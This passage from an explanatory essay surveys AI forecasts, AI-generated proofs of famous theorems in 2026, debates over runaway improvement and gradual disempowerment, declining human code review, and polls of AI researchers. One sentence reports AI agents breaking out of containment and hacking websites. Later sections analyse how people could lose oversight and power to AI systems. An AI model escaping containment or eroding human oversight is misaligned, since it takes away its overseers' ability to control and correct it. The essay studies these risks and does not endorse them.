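The proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about twenty months. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to extract the ideas and explain them in their own terms.

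Not all of these results are long. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector. The problem asks whether every well-behaved operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. The paper gives a counterexample. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that a model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

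The division of labor between AI and researchers is unusually clear for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network, such as the least cable that will link every town in a region. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time is proportional to the size of the network. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it. The problem had been open for decades, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on it for about two years. The new method may save no time in practice, because the best earlier one was slower by a factor that grows so slowly that it would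 not exceed about 4 for any network that could exist.

On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results at once. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) listed about a dozen that could each have been the result of the year in its area, and thought that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Moshkovitz had spent much of her career trying to prove. She found the paper on it so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it.

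Mathematicians have lost much of the work that Myhrvold thought was safe. He had qualified this with "at least for now", and people still have plenty to do in understanding the proofs and choosing the questions, but they are no longer the only ones solving famous open problems. He was also too pessimistic about robots. In the same article, which Gwern quotes, he called running over rough terrain all but impossible for machines of the foreseeable future. In January 2022, researchers in Zurich described a four-legged robot that had walked up a Swiss mountain trail in 31 minutes, four minutes faster than the time suggested for hikers.

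### Machines that prove limits on machines

Several of the new theorems show that particular problems are hard. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is NP-hard. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that theorists had long treated as a warm-up for it. A machine can discover such limits while still being subject to them, much as Aaronson had argued years earlier about human mathematicians and P ≠ NP.

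But the two companies also refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent because of this, then raised it to 96 after the VP ≠ VNP proofs. Most theorists had believed the hypothesis, so its refutation is a warning to anyone who bases a forecast about AI on the difficulty of some class of problems.

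The clearest example of an improvement with a known ceiling is matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the time in training and running neural networks. The schoolbook method for multiplying two tables of *n* by *n* numbers takes about *n*³ steps. In October OpenAI published a method that takes about *n*^(9/4). The following month it proved that no method can have a lower exponent, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. For tables of 10,000 by 10,000, the number of steps would fall from a trillion to a billion if the constant factors were equal, which they almost certainly are not. If the method had been practical, AI would have greatly sped up its own central calculation, but only once. The theorem limits only the exponent, so people and machines can still improve the constants, the chips and the design of the networks.

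### Dates the believers gave

Believers' errors were mostly about timing. *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, begins with forecasts by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research. The table lists some of its older entries.

| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
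| Simon | 1965 | Machines will do any work a person can do | 1985 | No machine came close |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not | 2000 | Nobody built one |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be substantially solved | 1997 | AI was still a set of narrow techniques |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers will have humanlike abilities | About 2010 | AI was still narrow |

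These forecasts come from a site that collects failures, so they don't show how often believers are right. But the five forecasters were prominent researchers, and the one forecast here that has clearly come true did so 29 years late. Good's earlier guess of 1978 was also wrong.

Vinge did better with his 1993 forecast that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Nobody had created it by 2023, when the best public model, GPT-4, could pass a bar examination but made elementary mistakes. But Vinge's forecast was only about the means, and if researchers soon build such a machine from networks like those of 2023, one could fairly say that the means existed by then. He also gave a range of 2005 to 2030 for the creation of superhuman intelligence, which has four years left.

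Kurzweil made many forecasts for specific years, and his score depends on who grades them. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, judged more than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 false.

His hardware forecast is easier to check. He expected that by about 2020 a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he estimated at ten quadrillion calculations a second. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a popular graphics card released that year, sold for $699 and did about 30 trillion ordinary calculations a second, or about 240 trillion of the less precise kind that neural networks use. A thousand dollars' worth of these cards would have been too slow by a factor of about 235 for ordinary calculations, or about 30 for the less precise kind.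 If computing power per dollar doubled every year, as he assumed, closing that gap would take five to eight years.

Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecast, human-level AI by 2029, is still open and looks much less strange than it did in 2005. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor has bet him that no machine will pass the Turing test by then. In a 2025 version of the test at the University of California, San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time after five-minute chats. The bet requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass.

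Optimists have often predicted recent AI progress better than cautious forecasters have. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people whose earlier predictions were unusually accurate, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Williams contrasts the superforecasters' estimate with a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well.

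Kokotajlo's later dates have been less steady. He was the lead author of "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which machines take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. He and his co-authors then postponed their forecast for superintelligence to 2034 because progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that their forecasts had shortened dramatically again by November 2026. He points out that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the predicted date of an event, which explains the swings and is a reason not to put much trust in any particular year.

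### Aaronson and Hofstadter change their minds

Aaronson's main reason for doubt in 2008 was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that they would probably have to settle first. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he wrote that, if forced to guess, he would say human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia, though he allowed for surprises. He was not convinced that a singularity would come even by 2300.

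Yudkowsky objected in the comments that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far away. Yudkowsky wrote that atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible when it was a hundred years off, and still looked that way when it was five years off. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post *Aaronson on Singularity* complained that Aaronson had not justified his estimate of centuries. Both objections now look right. Yudkowsky's also applies to anyone who was sure that AI was near, and he said so himself, since he thought Moore's law didn't help predict when it would arrive.

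In September 2026 Aaronson wrote that the singularity "*has already started*" but was very unevenly distributed. He still unloaded the dishwasher, but he expected that nobody would ever again need him to prove a theorem. He recalled that even his most skeptical colleagues would once have agreed that the warning signs to wait for were AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites, and machines solving Millennium Prize problems. He thought both had now appeared, and he said that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and he himself had been wrong.

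Two months later, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) described how AI had settled a question about quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. On November 25 he wrote that the past week was very much how he had always imagined the beginning of a singularity. He hoped it would be a singularity only for hard mathematical problems. For the first time, he felt that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away.

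His test was whether the news would have looked to him like the start of a singularity twenty years earlier. That is a fair way to decide whether he should change his mind about what machines can do, but it can't show whether machines now speed up their own development enough for it to keep accelerating. Companies could produce the same theorems just by spending far more each year.

One of Aaronson's arguments from 2008 still holds. He doubted that superhuman machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Any computer above a certain threshold can simulate any other, so he thought people would be able to follow the machines' thinking, but only in extreme slow motion. That description fits well with a proof that a machine finds quickly and mathematicians need years to absorb.

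Hofstadter changed his mind earlier and more unhappily. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he speculated that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, in which case it might get bored and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Hofstadter decided that chess required less thought than he had supposed. That conclusion was reasonable, but it also shows how a skeptic can keep a general belief after any number of failed predictions. Aaronson complains about people who do this whenever AI passes a test they had set.

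In a June 2022 essay for *The Economist*, Hofstadter reported that GPT-3 gave confident answers to nonsense questions, such as one about the world record for walking across the English Channel. He took this as evidence of emptiness behind its fluent prose. In the summer of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, he told an interviewer that his core beliefs were collapsing and that human beings would soon be eclipsed. He had always thought that machines capable of this were too far off to worry about. He still disliked what language models wrote, and that summer he published a complaint about GPT-4's attempt to imitate his style. Like Aaronson, he had changed his mind about how capable machines had become and how quickly.

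### Walsh, Brooks and LeCun

Toby Walsh had less to retract, since he expected machines to match people. His 2018 book *2062* is named for the year by which he thought they would, somewhat later than the date in his paper. If machines do so in the next few years, his forecast will have been decades too late. His main claim, that they would not then improve at a runaway pace, will still be untested.

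Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and grades them every New Year's Day. He predicted that laboratories would demonstrate a conversational program that could keep track of a long context no earlier than 2023, which was about right. Most of his doubts concern physical abilities and common sense. He predicted that a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog would appear no earlier than 2048, and he did not expect to see one in his lifetime that understands people as well as a six-year-old does. In September 2025 he argued that humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands skillfully from videos, because videos contain no information about touch. The proofs of 2026 are little evidence for or against these forecasts, because none of them required manual skill.

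Yann LeCun has been the most prominent critic of language models among the pioneers of deep learning. In a January 2022 interview he said that even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because he thought no text explained this. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun still kept his broader view that predicting text is the wrong route to human-level intelligence. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict events in the physical world. He has long expected machines to surpass people eventually, but gradually.

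Brooks and LeCun made these statements before the proofs of autumn 2026. LeCun's example about the table failed because he underestimated how much a network can learn from text. He could still be right that language models will fall short in the physical world, and he could use his company to show it.

### Runaway growth is still a forecast

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, still states flatly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. This claim is risky to make without a date, given how earlier claims of this kind have fared.

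Williams accepts that AI is moving in the direction that believers predicted, but he thinks self-improvement may be slower than they expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and its effects on the world more gradual. He thinks the best skeptical arguments support no more than these doubts, and that none of them is conclusive.

The forecasts that have failed so far are mostly about the direction of AI progress, not its speed. Events have refuted the claims that machines would need a theory of the brain and that difficult mathematics would remain a human task. The disagreement about speed concerns events that have not happened yet. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The same month, Mowshowitz put the chance that AI would be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under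 half, and warned that some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

Kokotajlo and the economist Ege Erdil compared their forecasts on a podcast at the end of November. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that a plan was needed at either probability. Erdil's middle estimate for full automation is 2040.

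Both also made forecasts for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI by then to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Anyone will be able to check Erdil's forecasts by watching AI play the games and robots fold the laundry. If Kokotajlo's superintelligence arrives on time, researchers will still have to work out how much of the progress came from AI improving AI and how much came from companies buying more chips and hiring more people.

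## Whether more capable machines would leave people without influence or use

Even if superintelligence arrives, the argument for the singularity still depends on its last premise, that improvement continues until people no longer matter to what happens next. Most of the technical debate does not address this premise, and expertise in algorithms is less useful for judging it. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society come more from beliefs about the history of technology than from technical knowledge.

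People could stop mattering in at least three ways. Employers might no longer need them for work, scientific discovery might no longer require them, or they might lose their power over decisions. Any of these can happen without the others. People could stay busy and still be powerless, as enslaved workers on a plantation did nearly all the work and had almost no power. Citizens could also stay in charge of a country that had automated every job, much as a retired shareholder still votes on who runs the company. Good was writing about discovery when he said that human scientists might have to take a back seat, while Vinge's claim that a superhuman machine would not be humanity's tool was about power.

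### Ability and power

The most developed argument that people will keep their influence comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even technologies as important as electricity as "normal", and they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they deny that greater capability automatically brings power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Human biology has hardly changed since prehistoric times, so they attribute people's great power to knowledge and tools. They see AI as another tool, so they think the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI.

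Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who studies AI governance, also treats intelligence as a property of whole societies. In a September blog post, *AI will not "launch" again*, Bryson (2026) wrote that one could say superintelligence has been under way for the 10,000 years that people have had writing. Writing lets people keep what they learn and build on the work of strangers, so a society can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Bryson attributes the accelerating growth of the human population to this. The details are imprecise, because the oldest known writing is only a little over 5,000 years old and population growth has been slowing since the 1960s. But if the general idea is right, people have already lived through an intelligence explosion and are still in charge.

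Bryson sees today's problems as failures of government. She thinks there is plenty of work to do, but the market pays badly for it. A company that makes a penny from each of half the people on the internet becomes rich, whereas caring for one disabled person takes all of a carer's time and will never scale. She concludes that governments have to redistribute money in a way that still gives people reasons to work and build communities.

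History is a weak guide here, though, because every earlier gain in collective intelligence depended on people's work. A society that wanted to use writing, for example, needed more people who could read. People might not keep their position through a gain that needs fewer of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison has a related weakness, because people using AI can stay ahead of AI alone only if they add something. In chess they no longer do, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a player paired with a program can hardly do better than follow its advice. They expect few real tasks to be like chess, and they make two testable predictions. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Theorem proving, at least, already looks more like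 chess than it did when they wrote.

### Decades of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that new abilities take decades to change an economy. Someone has to turn a method into a product, users have to learn when to trust it, and organizations have to reorganize around it. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about forty years after the first central power station, once owners had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. A program can master chess by playing itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a car that learns from its mistakes on a public road may kill someone.

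In July 2026, Narayanan updated the argument in a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he says that a lab may achieve recursive self-improvement. But he thinks people wrongly conflate four achievements: AI that builds its successor, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies any of the others. A self-improving system might become much faster and cheaper to run, because speed and cost are easy to measure, without becoming more creative. Even a brilliant system would have to wait for clinical trials, which can take ten to fifteen years and thousands of patients.

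Narayanan also reported that, over about two years, models from three leading companies became much more accurate on two tests, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time may do seven of ten kinds of task perfectly and fail at the other three, so a company can safely automate the seven. Another agent with the same accuracy may fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, so somebody has to check everything it does. Narayanan says that the agent benchmarks he and his colleagues examined give both agents the same score.

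These arguments are mainly about timing. Narayanan himself expects AI to transform the economy within a couple of decades, as organizations remove the obstacles one by one. A slow change gives people more time to adapt and pass laws than the sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared, but it does not determine what position people will be in afterward. In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

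### Programmers as an early case

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will increasingly specify what machines should do and check what they have done. Programmers adopted AI early, so their experience is the best available test of whether employers will still need people. Narayanan divides their job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering software that someone is accountable for. He estimates that writing and debugging made up only about a third of the job before AI. By Brooks's arithmetic, eliminating that third would raise output by 50 percent, and making it 2.8 times as fast would raise it by 27 percent.

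The largest study found a gap of about this size between code written and software released. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and had records of which AI tools each one used. They compared changes in output between developers who adopted a tool and similar developers who had not. With tools that complete a line of code, developers saved 40 percent more changes to their projects. The cumulative increase was 140 percent with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180 percent with agents that work alone. According to MIT Sloan, however, the 180 percent increase in coding led to only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more software releases. Quartz (2026) gives different figures for the latest tools, 741 percent more lines of code and 20 percent more releases,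 which make the gap look wider.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of just 0.25, meaning that one is a very poor substitute for the other. If the two mattered equally at the start, the formula for an automated lab's output would cap output at 26 percent above the starting level, however much AI effort a company added. They also found somewhat more new apps in four app stores but no increase in total use, so some of the extra software may have had few users. This is good evidence that software companies still needed people in the first half of 2026. But the estimate would change if AI learned to do the remaining steps, and matching cannot rule out that keen adopters were about to become more productive anyway.

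In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and removed general trends by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

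The company approached its target in the tenth month. Output per developer rose about 12 percent when the developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level under the strictest controls. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues are confident that AI raised output but much less sure by how much, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, so it is closer to a best case than an average one.

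Higher output per programmer could lead companies to want more programmers or fewer. Narayanan argues that demand for work often rises when it becomes cheaper. Employment of radiologists has grown in the decade since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would be nearly extinct within five years. Translators' employment has been roughly stable, although machine translation came close to human quality almost a decade ago. He also cites bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines made branches cheaper to run. But automation can increase employment for decades and then reduce it. The number of American tellers has fallen by well over a third since the late 2000s, as customers moved to online banking.

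Employment in office work as a whole looks more worrying, but the cause is uncertain. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, estimates that the United States has fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The size of this gap depends on assuming that the trend would have continued. Higher interest rates and companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic probably explain part of it.

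The institute says the gap comes from employers not hiring people rather than laying them off, and names AI as a possible cause. Narayanan bases one of his arguments on layoffs. He and Kapoor looked at companies that had blamed AI for layoffs and found that every one was under financial pressure and had reason to want an excuse. That is a fair reason to distrust such announcements, but a study of layoffs cannot detect jobs that companies decided not to fill.

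### Papers that their authors do not understand

AI now generates proofs and algorithms that experts had sought for decades, so researchers have had to ask what they still contribute to discovery. This became a practical question for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

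The committee therefore adopted experimental rules for the 2027 conference. Submissions are public and list their authors' names, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI. In *How Will We Judge?*, Lance Fortnow described a related proposal from a group of theory faculty, who urged hiring committees to test how well candidates understand their own papers.

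The rules are evidence of what the committee fears, but they don't show how many authors cannot explain their own theorems. Still, such rules would have been unnecessary when proving a theorem required understanding it. In this field, a person's name on a paper is now weak evidence that they were needed to discover the result.

Narayanan thinks it is a mistake to treat science as a matter of getting from problems to solutions. He considers human understanding central to why people do science, and he predicts new jobs for people who extract it from what machines produce. He also opposes automating peer review, because machines would then set the direction of research. But people can want to understand a discovery without being necessary to it. An engineer can use a computer-checked theorem that nobody understands, and a machine can use it to prove the next one. If people remain in science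 mainly to understand its results, they are its audience. Choosing the questions as well would give them a larger role and some power over decisions.

### Losing influence without an explosion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose their power without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any machine plotting against them. In their view, institutions serve people partly because people deliberately pressure them by voting, striking or boycotting, but more because institutions cannot run without people. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, so companies mostly make things people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content. Even destructive ideologies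 have needed living followers to spread them.

If machines do all this work better and more cheaply, those reasons weaken together. A government funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens' consent less. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on changing laws and public opinion, and a company that holds back loses business to competitors that replace people. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in how the economy or culture develops. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. In the worse outcome, machines outcompete people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

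This scenario does not require runaway growth. Even with a returns exponent below 1, capability eventually passes any fixed level, including the level at which machines are cheaper than people at most jobs. Disproving the intelligence explosion would therefore not rule out gradual disempowerment, though a low ceiling on what machines can do would prevent it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption could fail, but it is much weaker than Good's.

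Rising wages would also be consistent with the scenario. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow during the early years of automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. While some tasks still require people, cheap machine work makes those tasks more valuable. Once only a few remain, too many people compete for them and wages fall. Both sides would expect radiologists to be in high demand at this stage, as they are in 2026.

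It is doubtful that becoming unnecessary would make people powerless. Retired people do little paid work, yet they have a great deal of influence in most democracies because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments still depend on everyone else, and that nobody has seen a state that needed none of its citizens. Neither side can settle this with history. A lasting fall in workers' share of income would be an early warning. Kulveit and colleagues say that share has been remarkably stable in the United States for more than a century.

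The two camps agree more than their titles suggest. Narayanan says a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems had good aims. He thinks laws and politics can prevent it, while Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor present their essay as a description, a prediction and a recommendation, but their recommendation that people stay in control is not evidence that people will do so.

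### Whether people keep checking

The disagreement about power depends partly on how competition affects human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to preserve it, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close oversight to lose to companies that hand more decisions to AI. Code review offers a small test of these predictions. Traditionally, before a change goes into a company's software, another programmer reads it and can reject it.

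At the company that He and colleagues studied, people gave up part of this role within months. By the end, the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI, and each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment. Developers did not have to undo or repair accepted changes more often than before, so the company had no visible reason to reverse course.

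Public projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for a project got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that publish AI research code. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such a trace. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active users caused it. The review rate for "fleet operators", a term that suggests people running many agents at once, was already only about 50 percent in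 early 2024, before such agents were in use, and later fell below 30 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated some of this in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They warn that if a person has to approve every action, either the person tends to approve without checking or the system loses out to a less safe one. They put more trust in periodic audits, alarms that call a person when something looks wrong, limits on what a system can access, and automatic shutoffs. People can keep control this way without reading every line, much as an airline's managers do not inspect every bolt. This works only if somebody still understands the system well enough to notice when the audits are checking the wrong things.

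The review figures fit Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism better than the expectation that people will move into checking, since the company cut back on human work in checking itself. But its managers still chose the target and bought the tools, and they could restore human review at any time if they accepted slower releases. They would lose that power only if competition made the delay unworkable, or if nobody on the staff could still read the code.

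## What AI researchers said when asked, 2008 to 2026

Since 2008, magazines, scientific societies and research groups have surveyed researchers to find out how many agree with the views individual computer scientists express in essays. They asked different people different questions, so their results do not form a single trend, but a few changes in opinion are large enough to see anyway.

### Panels and early polls

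In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large engineering society, published a special report on the singularity. The magazine printed essays by Vinge and several critics, and asked well-known technologists and scholars whether they expected a singularity. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, called himself a skeptic and admitted that he did not know why. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer maker Palm and later took up brain research, thought that machine intelligence would never rise explosively, because intelligence comes largely from experience and training. The psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out that people can easily imagine futures that never arrive, such as domed cities and commuting by jet pack. Hofstadter doubted that the singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries. The computer designer Gordon Bell broadly accepted the idea but had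 trouble seeing the specific steps that would lead to it.

The editors chose whom to ask, so these answers show what doubts people had but not how common those doubts were. Hawkins gave a reason similar to one Walsh gave eight years later. Moore offered only an intuition, though readers probably took it more seriously because of his reputation.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, came closer to stating a collective opinion. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits for genetic engineering in 1975. Its members included the prominent researchers Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian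 Thrun and Manuela Veloso. That August, the chairs reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They thought the field should explain to the public why its scientists were comfortable about these prospects. Some members wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly and work out how likely it was.

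The chairs were summarizing a discussion, so we cannot tell from their wording how many members disagreed. Their summary is also not independent of the skeptical statements that followed, because some of the same people were involved in both. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote the skeptical 2015 article in the ACM's magazine, and Etzioni ran a much-quoted poll in 2016.

Other groups gave very different answers. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Many of them expected human-level AI within a few decades. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups and received 170 replies. They asked how soon machines would greatly surpass people in most professions once human-level AI existed. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance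 within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers, the medians were 5 and 50 percent.

Etzioni, who by 2016 was running an AI institute that Paul Allen had founded, thought such samples misrepresented the field. In March of that year he had the AAAI survey its Fellows, 193 senior researchers it had honored. The AAAI quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked them only when they thought "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never.

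Etzioni combined the "more than 25 years" and "never" groups and concluded that 92.5 percent considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. But only the 20 who answered "never" rejected the possibility. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in 2900 would both have chosen "more than 25 years". The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected at the time that Etzioni had used the poll to argue that experts saw no threat, although he had not asked them about threats. He had not asked about runaway improvement either. The Fellows were right that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years, but it is too early to judge their other answers.

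In 2017 Walsh polled about 200 AI and robotics researchers and more than 500 readers of a news website. The researchers' median date for an even chance of human-level machines was in the early 2060s, about two decades later than the readers' median of around 2040.

### The survey of 2,778 authors

The largest survey to ask directly about an intelligence explosion took place in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this loop could make progress more than ten times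 as fast.

The median answer was "even chance", which the survey defined as 41 to 60 percent. Two further questions asked what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. These were the median answers:

| Outcome | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than people in all professions | 10% | 60% |

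Most of these researchers therefore did not expect the sudden takeoff that Naam and Walsh attacked, but did not rule it out. They thought a slower version was more likely than not. All of these answers assume that machines have already reached human level, so a researcher who expected that to take five hundred years could still have given the argument an even chance.

These opinions had hardly changed in seven years. When AI Impacts first asked machine-learning researchers the question in 2016, 29 percent considered the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21 percent gave it about an even chance, and 50 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The 2016 medians were also the same as those in the table, except for the last, which was 50 percent.

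Opinions about when machines would reach human level changed much more. In the 2022 round, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. Fourteen months later, that date had moved to 2047. The first release of a language model that everyone could try made researchers expect capable machines sooner, which reduced doubt about the original argument's first premise. It did little to change their minds about the second premise, which concerns how such machines would affect the pace of progress.

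The respondents were not especially good at predicting which abilities would come first. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. AI had done both mathematical tasks within three years.

### Doubts about current methods

For a report published in March 2025, an AAAI panel asked a narrower question, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, 76 percent thought this unlikely or very unlikely. A researcher could give that answer and still expect AGI within ten years by some other method, as LeCun does, though newspapers and skeptics often cite the figure as evidence that researchers do not believe in AGI. The answer also depends on what a respondent counts as a current approach. Companies had recently begun training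 language models to reason at length before answering, which some respondents may have regarded as more scaling and others as something new.

An even larger survey suggests that most researchers did not doubt AGI itself. In a University College London poll of 4,260 researchers from the summer of 2024, 51 percent considered AGI inevitable and 24 percent disagreed (Tech Brew, 2025). The poll also included an open question about what worried respondents most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an account by the team that ran the poll, says the answers told "a very different story" from the public alarm about threats to human existence. The two results are compatible because a researcher can expect AGI and worry more about misuse or misinformation.

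### Forecasts that events overtook

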